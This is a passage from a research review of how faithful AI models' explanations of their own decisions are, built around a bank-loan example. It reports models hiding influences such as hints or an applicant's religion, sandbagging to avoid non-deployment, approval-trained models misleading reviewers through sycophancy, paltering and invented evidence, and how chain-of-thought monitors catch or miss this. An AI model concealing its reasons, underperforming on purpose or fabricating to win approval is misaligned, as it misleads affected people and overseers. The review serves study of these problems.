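Mayne and colleagues also swapped each explanation for one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations improved predictions more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but the substitutes still delivered roughly nine tenths of the gain. An outside model has no access to what happened inside the model it is explaining, so most of the gain in this test comes from good guesses about how such models behave.

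For an affected person, the failures matter more than the average. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

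The predictors in that study were all models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also used people, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive, though it covered only one domain.

### Larger models and longer explanations

An insertion test that only checks whether explanations mention influential words is easy to cheat, because an explanation that repeats the whole input mentions all of them. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention inserted words that made no difference. One of their scores is the correlation between how much an inserted word influenced the model and whether the explanation mentions it, which is zero for a model that mentions everything or nothing.

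When influential words are rare, irrelevant mentions lower this correlation sharply, so a less complete explanation can score higher. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 inserted words change a model's answer. The model's short explanations mention 8 of those 20 words and 49 of the other 980, while its long ones mention 16 of the 20 and 294 of the 980. The correlation is about 0.21 for the short explanations and 0.15 for the long ones, although the long ones disclose twice as many real influences. Siegel and colleagues found this effect in practice when a model appeared more faithful after they asked it to be concise. An applicant looking for grounds to appeal might well prefer the long explanations, while a loan officer with a backlog might prefer the short ones.

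Their alternative score uses explanations of several lengths and measures how well, across all of them, the mentions separate influential words from those that weren't. On this and every other score they tried, more accurate models gave more faithful explanations, as did larger models within each family. The study covered 75 models, so the trend is well supported for the tasks they used, mostly common-sense questions.

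Explanations may not keep getting more faithful with model size among the strongest models. In prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues, faithfulness rose steadily with size across six Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops helping past a modest level of capability. A bank that replaces a small model with a large one may get more faithful explanations, but it has little reason to expect the same from switching between two frontier models.

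### Why a gain on one test may not carry over

If all faithfulness tests measured the same quality, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with three small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them with one test, and trained the model towards the best one and, in some runs, away from the worst. They then scored the trained model on the remaining tests.

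Four of their tests check the answer after cutting the chain of thought short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless filler, or rewording part of it. Training on one of these tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 combinations for one question set and 51 of 72 for the other, compared with about 36 expected by chance in each.

This is partly because the tests reward different behaviour. If a model relies on its written reasoning, cutting or corrupting the text should change the answer, but rewording it should not. A model that learns to react strongly to changes in its reasoning may also react to harmless ones. Training on the inserted-mistake test worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases.

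Training on a test that edits the model itself transferred better, improving scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 combinations. This test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. However, the thesis mentioned above cites work in which unlearning irrelevant content also changed the score substantially, so the score may partly reflect general damage to the model.

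The average improvements in this study were also tiny, around 0.01 to 0.02 on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1, and some of the apparent gains and losses may be noise. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no test is authoritative enough to settle disagreements among the others. A developer who announces "more faithful" explanations should therefore say which test they improved on.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

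Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two eight-billion-parameter models to give faithful explanations. They inserted a random word or a hint, such as a teacher's supposed opinion about the answer, into each question. They rewarded a model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer and for omitting one that had not. The two cases were equally common in training, so always mentioning the insertion was no better than guessing.

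Before training, the correlation between influence and mention was near zero. After training, it reached 0.54 and 0.40 for random words, 0.66 and 0.61 for hints, and up to 0.69 on types of questions the models had not trained on. The models did not achieve this by copying out the question.

The researchers also trained versions of the models simply to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These versions became fairly good at detecting influence. When they had to explain a decision, though, they often wrote that the word had no effect. A model can evidently have the relevant information and still leave it out of its explanation. (The paper gives identical scores for detecting and disclosing hints, so one pair may be a copying error.)

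The training had narrow effects. One model trained on random words scored 0.18 on hints, but the other showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not help with random words. Nothing in these results suggests that a model trained this way would disclose the influence of a postcode. The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model detected no influence, which could remove context an overseer needs.

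Another problem with the scores is that Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and kept using those records as training altered the model. They note that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old records, which would mean the decisions had changed to fit the explanations. Repeating the experiment with records updated at every step would show whether this happened.

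### Several defensible explanations of one decision

Faithfulness tests can rule an explanation out, but several explanations of the same decision may pass. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this matters whenever provider and recipient have opposed interests. A developer debugging a model can try several methods and learn from each, but a bank facing an unhappy applicant can, without stating anything false, choose whichever explanation is hardest to challenge.

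Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. When inputs interact, there is no unique mathematical way to divide the credit among them, so every method has to make assumptions. They applied four attribution methods to one person's result from one model, and the methods gave different answers about which features mattered most. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

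The provider also chooses the model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision. On a medical dataset, the SHAP attributions of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

Even with the bank's two-term formula, SHAP's explanation depends on which reference group the bank picks, because that group's average serves as the baseline. If the bank uses successful applicants, who average 48,000 euros and one missed payment, income accounts for −0.16 of the gap between her score and the group's average, and payments for −0.09. If it uses people who average 33,000 euros and half a missed payment, income accounts for −0.01 and payments for −0.135. Both calculations are correct, but "mainly your income" would give her nothing to dispute,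 while "almost entirely your missed payments" might prompt her to ask which payments the bank meant.

An auditor with full access can inspect the method, its settings, the model and the reference group, and can rerun the explanation with other choices. A loan officer may be able to ask colleagues about these or, if the software allows it, change an entry and see the new score. The applicant gets one finished explanation and can check only whether the facts it states about her are true. She cannot see the settings, the reference group or the counterfactuals that the software discarded, or resubmit her file with one entry changed.

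Affected people can't easily tell whether their explanations are faithful by pooling what they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers explanations that describe a model only in a small region around one person. To check such an explanation, a group needs other people who fall in the same region. If one applicant in a million does, the group needs millions of members to find a few. With many features, the regions can be even smaller. The proof does not cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region.

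Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that common explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, do not usefully narrow down what a complex model could be. If a bank tells an applicant that an income just over 38,000 would have been enough, she will naturally assume that 39,000 would be too, but she has no grounds for that if the model could be any function. To give her grounds, the bank would also have to disclose that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for similar cases.

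Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can query a system should test its decisions directly and ignore the provider's explanations. That is good advice for finding discrimination across many cases, but it doesn't help an applicant who can't query the system. They also show only that providers have room to choose among explanations, not that banks exploit it. Much of the difficulty disappears if the model is simple enough to publish, since an applicant who has the formula, the threshold and her own file doesn't need SHAP.

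### When an explanation can be both plausible and faithful

An accurate model probably handles an ordinary task by relying on much the same considerations as a sensible person would, so the explanation that sounds right may also be the true one. Siegel and colleagues think this is likely for the common-sense questions in their study.

This stops working when a model relies on something people would object to. A faithful explanation of Claude's loan decisions would sometimes have had to cite religion, which a bank's customers would not have accepted. Siegel and colleagues warn that tests on ordinary tasks could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly hide reasons people dislike, which training for human approval might encourage. Mayne and colleagues found no sign of this in their income data, where misleading explanations were associated with education and occupation rather than sex or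 race, but their models had no clear incentive to hide anything.

Accuracy is also an average, while an appeal concerns one decision, often a wrong one. When the decision is wrong because the model did not reason sensibly, an explanation that sounds sensible is likely to be false. But when the model handled bad data correctly, as in the loan example, even a plausible and faithful explanation does not reveal the mistake.

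## Chain of thought as the stated reason for a decision

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads each applicant's whole file. Three texts could then be taken as the model's reasons: the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, and a rationale, which a model writes when asked to justify an existing answer.

Developers mostly decide which text each reader sees. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries and withhold the raw text. The developers and their monitoring models can read the raw text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can also read that model's raw text. A loan officer at a bank that rents a closed model would see a summary or a rationale, and the applicant would probably get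 a sentence or two based on it.

Researchers also use "chain of thought" to mean the visible step-by-step answer that a chat model gives when a user asks it to think aloud. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trust such answers less than the hidden reasoning of newer models, because training pushes the answers, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless. Developers usually train the hidden reasoning only indirectly, by rewarding good final answers.

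### Reasoning that a model needs, and reasoning that it doesn't

A chain of thought can be part of the computation that produces an answer. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and so can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing the next piece of text. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Korbak and colleagues compare this use of text to working memory. They argue that on sufficiently hard tasks the text must contain some of the reasoning behind the answer, and that people can usually understand it because models learn from human language. The text may still omit other relevant reasoning.

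On easier tasks, a model can reach its answer without writing anything first. It may still write out reasoning because of what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud, but that reasoning may only justify an answer it would have given anyway.

Many loan decisions are probably easy enough for a model to make without a chain of thought. Weighing an income against a payment record takes few steps, and forming an overall impression of a file may require no written steps at all. The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that the model couldn't have reached its decision without it, and that argument may not apply to many ordinary decisions about people.

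### Hints that change the answer

Hint experiments are insertion tests for chains of thought. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and pick out the cases where the model switches to that answer. The disclosure rate is the share of those cases in which the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, before models with long hidden reasoning were common. They found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion swayed models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step explanations. Anthropic tested newer reasoning models in 2025 and, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), found disclosure rates of 25% for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so readers can't take length as a sign of openness.

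Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers they switched. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. Models disclosed an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time.

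These figures are higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young says the gap probably comes from more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of disclosure. The choice of judge also has a large effect on the rates. For Young's main results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning disclosed the hint. With keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rises to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rises from 53.9% to 97.3%.

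The method also attributes every switch to the hint, although a model may sometimes have switched for another reason and had nothing to disclose. The rates may not apply to the closed models that a bank is likely to rent. Still, even the more lenient judge found no disclosure in about one case in six.

The raw chain of thought at least discloses more than the answer does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model's answer followed a hint and searched both the chain of thought and the answer for keywords related to that hint.

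| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An overseer who reads both the reasoning and the answer would find a mention of the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for a user who sees only the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, 93% of the reasoning texts contained a keyword but none of the answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in just 19.6% of cases.

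The true gap may be smaller. Reasoning texts can run to thousands of words, and the keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", so some matches are probably accidental. A short answer also has less room for detail. Young suggests that training may teach models to leave suspicious-looking influences out of the answer, but the keyword counts aren't enough to distinguish that from brevity.

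### Readers who can't check the answer

Hint experiments measure what a text contains, but not how people use it. Palod and colleagues studied how people use it with 125 high school graduates, chosen because they could follow a scientific argument but probably not solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $3 for taking part, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

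The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's raw chain of thought, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, a rationale for the answer by DeepSeek-V3, or arguments by DeepSeek-V3 both for and against the answer. In the table, h is again the share of right answers that people accepted, and f is the share of wrong answers they accepted.

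| What participants saw | h | f | h − f | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning and one-sided rationales make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's table doesn't support this for raw reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided rationale raised both. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was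 highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, compared with 41.9% for raw reasoning and 40.9% for arguments on both sides.

With so few people, many of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers compared every other condition with the two-sided arguments, using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and problems. Compared with people who saw two-sided arguments, those who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging correctly, and those who saw the one-sided rationale had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer. These gaps are 7.3 and 11.1 percentage points, or 0.15 and 0.22 on Cohen's h, a standardised scale on which 0.2 is conventionally small. Without the statistical model, both gaps are compatible with no effect. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer two-sided arguments to a one-sided rationale, but the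 researchers found no difference in accuracy between two-sided arguments and raw reasoning.

It is also unclear how the opposing arguments would help. In one example from the paper, the AI solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution, without identifying an actual one. A list like that could cast doubt on any answer. A more specific objection would be more useful. For the loan, it might be that the refusal is wrong if either missed payment belongs to someone else, which the officer could check.

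Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They said the one-sided rationale helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the raw reasoning, even though a different model had written the rationale afterwards. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the raw reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged 55.8% correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second.

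### Readers who can find the mistake

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) used much easier material. The researchers recruited 50 people in university classes and gave them arithmetic, logic and factual questions with solutions of about four steps. GPT-5 wrote each solution in six formats. The researchers planted one mistake in some of the solutions and asked participants which step, if any, was wrong. The table shows four of the formats.

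| Format | Flawed solutions flagged | Right step found, if they named one | Sound solutions flagged | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 of 50 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 of 50 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 of 50 |
| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 of 50 |

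People flagged more than nine in ten flawed solutions in every format, so the format mattered mainly for finding the faulty step. They did this best with plain reasoning, although slightly more people preferred the plan. Lim and colleagues also stress that the more elaborate formats caused more false alarms, but the difference was three responses and could easily be chance.

The high detection rates may be partly due to the experiment's design. Each participant saw all six versions of the same problem, some sound and some flawed, and could notice when one disagreed with the others. A loan officer gets one explanation and has nothing to compare it with. The experiment also asked people to find faulty steps, so it doesn't show whether seeing the reasoning makes them accept more wrong answers.

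### Readers who already have a view

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied moral judgements in *Critical or Compliant?*, where participants had their own opinions but could not look up the right answer. Each of 800 American crowd workers saw one picture with a short description of a situation, along with a chain of reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some chains had no planted errors, while others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

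They flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the missing steps. They also flagged 15.5% of the reasoning that had no planted error. The researchers also examined ordinary reasoning from six models, and missing steps were the most common flaw there. This kind of flaw matters in the loan example, where the reasoning includes no check of whether both missed payments belong to the applicant.

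How often people flagged an error also depended on the verdict. The researchers took the situations from a benchmark, a standard test set with agreed labels, and gave half of the participants a verdict that contradicted the label.

| Reasoning | Flagged when the verdict matched the label | Flagged when it contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
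| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People seem to judge an argument partly by its conclusion. But the 27% may not all be false alarms, because reasoning that leads to an unpopular moral verdict could contain a real mistake that the researchers didn't count. People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict about as much as people who saw reasoning without one. Everyone saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people trust a verdict more when it comes with reasoning.

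Tone had a smaller effect. Participants flagged 50.4% of the reasoning when it was hedged and 40.5% when it used phrases such as "without doubt", while agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues interpret the drop as weaker scrutiny. But these averages are too low to cover only flawed reasoning. They apparently include reasoning without planted errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.

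Models that check other models' reasoning also judge it partly by its conclusion. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find the first false step in 237 AI-written solutions to hard physics questions. Giving the models the correct answer made them about 30 percentage points more likely to flag solutions with wrong answers, but did not measurably help with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

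The researchers then misled seven of these models about the correct answer. When the researchers certified a flawed solution's wrong answer as correct, the share of flawed solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. When the researchers certified a wrong answer that contradicted a sound solution, the share of sound solutions flagged rose by 58 points. Some of this is reasonable, because a model that trusts the certified answer should conclude that a solution with a different answer contains an error. But in 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed a particular step, even though these solutions had no false step. A bank could weaken a monitoring model's check in the same way by presenting its decision as settled.

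The three studies with human readers got different results mainly because the readers could check different things. Lim and colleagues' participants could redo the sums and caught nearly all the errors. Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't, and even in the best conditions they judged only about 60% of the answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Park and colleagues' participants could compare the verdict with their own opinion, and their criticism tended to reflect that opinion. These results fit the maze experiments, in which explanations helped only when they made checking easier.

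The studies also showed people different kinds of text. Only Palod and colleagues used raw hidden reasoning, with its false starts and repeated checks. Lim and colleagues used short visible answers in several formats, and Park and colleagues used tidy arguments that GPT-4V had written on instruction. These differences may explain why people found the chain of thought the least helpful explanation in one study and the easiest to understand in another.

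A loan officer can't easily verify a credit judgement but has a firm idea of what a normal refusal looks like. The officer therefore resembles Palod's and Park's participants more than Lim's.

### The case for monitoring

A chain of thought can be useful to an overseer even when it is incomplete and not fully faithful. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, point out that models which exploit a flaw in a test or obey a malicious instruction on a website often write that they are doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can flag such text, and the developer can then block the action or investigate. The reasoning can also reveal that a model recognises it is being tested, which its actions alone might not show.

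Korbak and colleagues expect monitoring a model's chain of thought to work best for the most serious misbehaviour. A plan to sabotage a system and avoid detection probably takes many steps, so a model would have to write some of them down. The researchers admit that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that future models might disguise what they write or do more of their reasoning internally.

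In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how well monitoring works in 24 test environments. In one, they told a model that developers would not deploy it if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and in some runs the model wrote in its reasoning that it would deliberately choose a wrong answer. Their score multiplies the share of target cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it lets pass. A monitor that catches 80% of target cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

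Monitors that read only the chain of thought clearly outperformed monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, calls most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable", but reports very low scores on a test of whether reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user. This exception is worrying because hints that appealed to a professor's opinion also had a low disclosure rate under Young's main judge.

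Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also improved monitoring. The improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the model's reply, not the new reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that models disclose less in their answers to users than in their chains of thought, which is consistent with Young's keyword counts.

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on misbehaviour showing up in the text. A plan to cheat in the chain of thought is strong evidence of misbehaviour, but finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence of good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend using monitoring in addition to other safeguards.

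### Why the same text serves an applicant badly

An overseer can tolerate many missed cases because one pattern of misconduct usually appears in several places. Suppose applicants' religion sways 300 of a bank's 10,000 loan decisions, and the model's reasoning mentions religion in 40% of those 300, roughly the disclosure rate of the lowest-scoring model in Young's study. A monitor that reads the reasoning for every decision can find 120 examples, which is more than enough reason to stop using the model and test it. For the other 180 applicants, the reasoning mentions only debts and income, so they could rebut all of it and still not address the real reason.

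The two readers also have different resources for interpreting the text. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a property of the text and its reader together. They give the example of a faithful text in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. The overseer may know the common failures and have thousands of other texts to compare, while the applicant has only one text.

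Even a reason that appears in the raw text may have had little effect on the decision. The text can include ideas that the model considered and dropped. Young cites experiments on models' internal activity which suggest that models often settle on an answer early but keep writing. An applicant who disproves one remark in the text can't show that it affected the outcome, and the bank can reply that the decision rested on something else. A usable statement of reasons has to specify the grounds that the bank is prepared to defend.

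Showing applicants the raw chain of thought could also make it less useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues warn that if users can see the reasoning, developers may feel pressure to train it to look safe and avoid legal trouble. They therefore make no recommendation on whether to show it.

The raw text could still help the loan applicant if it happened to quote a missed payment she didn't recognise. But showing her the record itself, as Huang and Grote propose, is a more direct remedy.

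## What happens when explanations are trained to win approval

Developers who want better explanations need a way to score them. Faithfulness is hard to measure, and many wrong decisions never come to light, but approval is easy to count because a reviewer either accepts a recommendation or doesn't. Developers already train most language models on a form of approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

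### What a reward for approval pays for

Let r be the share of recommendations that are right (the earlier accuracy formula called it p). With h and f as before, the share of recommendations that a reviewer approves is

A = r × h + (1 − r) × f

As long as some recommendations are wrong, anything that raises f also raises A. A reward for approval therefore also pays for false acceptances.

In the invented example with 100 recommendations, explanations raised approvals from 70 (60 right and 10 wrong) to 88 (72 right and 16 wrong). Of the 18 added approvals, 12 were for right recommendations and 6 were for wrong ones, but a reward for approval counts all 18 as gains.

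A reward for approval may also depend only weakly on being right. Correcting one wrong recommendation adds h − f to the expected number of approvals. Without explanations, h − f was 25 points, so each correction added a quarter of an approval. To gain two approvals per 100 recommendations, a developer could raise the system's accuracy from 80% to 88%, or write explanations that raise f from 50% to 60%. With the persuasive explanations, h − f was only 10 points, so each correction added a tenth of an approval. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, h − f was negative for bare answers, so a model that answered more of those questions correctly would have won less approval.

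A developer could subtract a penalty of c for each false acceptance:

reward = approvals − c × false acceptances

| Penalty c | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 88 |
| 1 | 60 | 72 |
| 2 | 50 | 56 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 |

With c = 1, false acceptances don't affect the reward. With c = 2, a false acceptance lowers the reward as much as a right acceptance raises it, so the reward ranks the two versions as the number of correct decisions would. The persuasive explanations still score higher. They score lower only when c is above 3, which means treating one false acceptance as worse than losing two right ones. That may be reasonable if a wrong decision leaves someone without a home, but the developer has to choose the value of c deliberately.

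A bank can create the same pressure without training a model, by trying two styles of explanation and keeping the one that gets more approvals, say 88 rather than 70.

### More approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this kind of training affects human reviewers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people with reading experience had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The reviewers did not know whether an output came from a model before or after the training.

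The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and once with a reward model based on general chatbot ratings. For programs, they used an automatic reward that imitated the simple checks reviewers tended to make.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False acceptance rate f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
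| General chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Simple program checks | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs hardly became more correct. If correctness had not changed at all, the first row would imply that reviewers accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones. For programs, practically all of the added approvals would be errors, compared with only a third in the invented bank example.

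The models were small and are now old, and reviewers with more time would probably have caught more mistakes. However, a loan officer with a backlog may not have even three minutes to review a case. The question-answering task also resembles a recommendation with an explanation, although the arguments defended an answer rather than describing how the model reached it. Reviewers reported that the trained model sometimes defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

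*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied answers rather than explanations. It used models already optimised for user satisfaction in a simulated shop, where the assistant could see product features and the customer could see only prices. After the training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric (up 39.8%), vague qualifiers (up 26.8%), unverified claims (up 55.6%), and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead (up 57.8%).

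These four categories are somewhat subjective. Another language model did the labelling, and it usually matched the majority of human raters, but those raters agreed with one another very little. The figures for false claims are more reliable because the researchers controlled what information the assistant could see. When the information available to one model did not show whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed that it did in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9% before training. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of claiming that it had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

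After training, paltering also harmed the quality of customers' purchases more than the other three did. This matters for refusal notices because they can mislead even when every sentence is true, as the bank's notice did.

In a separate test without further training, Liang and colleagues told several commercial models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests. The models then used all four kinds of misleading language more often. A model that writes refusal notices for a bank is in much the same position.

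### How optimisation amplifies a preference

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on ratings increases it. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible response by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one:

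new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation. Sycophancy increases exactly when agreement is correlated with higher weight among the untrained model's responses to false beliefs. When β is small, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose a model initially agrees with a customer's false belief 40% of the time, and every agreeing response gets a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting response. Training raises the rate of agreement to 52% with β = 1 and to 83% with β = 4. If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, the rates would be under 2% and about 7%. Training has less effect on a model that rarely produces the behaviour, but strong optimisation can turn a small preference into a large one.

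If a few agreeing responses receive extremely high rewards, strong optimisation can favour agreement even if correcting responses score higher on average. A developer who checks only average scores could miss this.

Shapira and colleagues trace the preference to the people who compare responses. If these people favour agreement, the reward model will score it higher. In computational experiments, the researchers found that such gaps in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing, while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible.

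The work is about answers, but its main theorem covers any behaviour that someone can score. If loan officers prefer explanations that cite income and missed payments, training a model on their approval should make such explanations more common. This would happen even when the model relied on something else, provided it sometimes wrote such explanations before training.

Generating several responses and showing only the one with the highest reward similarly amplifies whatever is overrepresented among high-scoring responses. The effect gets stronger as the system generates more responses.

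### Training a model to persuade

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded a model directly for persuasion. They used records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. One model played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror that reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability.

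When the juror began at 10%, training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main prosecutor models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to inventing more than six. They also invented evidence in simulated house sales and nutrition advice, on which they had not trained.

The prosecutors used false information more often after training against a sceptical juror than against a neutral one. Sceptical reviewers are therefore not a sufficient safeguard if the reward depends only on persuading them. They may catch more weak arguments, but they also increase the incentive to strengthen arguments with false information.

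Some honest strategies also succeeded. Logical arguments were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so it would be wrong to attribute every invented fact to deliberate deception.

The researchers tried several remedies. Written guidance and honest examples helped at first, but further training on persuasion alone removed most of the benefit. Training the models to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at it but hardly changed their behavior as prosecutors. Penalizing each kind of misaligned strategy worked better. It cut the average number of such strategies by more than half, although it reduced coercion more than distortion.

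The penalty limited how much more persuasive the explanations became. With it, the shift in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter during training. When the two models trained without it and with less guidance, the shift grew by 76% and 132%. Some of this reduction is desirable because part of the earlier gain came from invented evidence. But a bank that measures explanations by whether people accept them would see only that the honest version performed worse.

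This study concerned arguments rather than explanations of a model's own decisions, and no human took part. The same model also served as the juror and identified which strategies the prosecutor had used, so its systematic errors could affect both results. The size of the effect on human reviewers is unknown.

### Explanations that omit a forbidden influence

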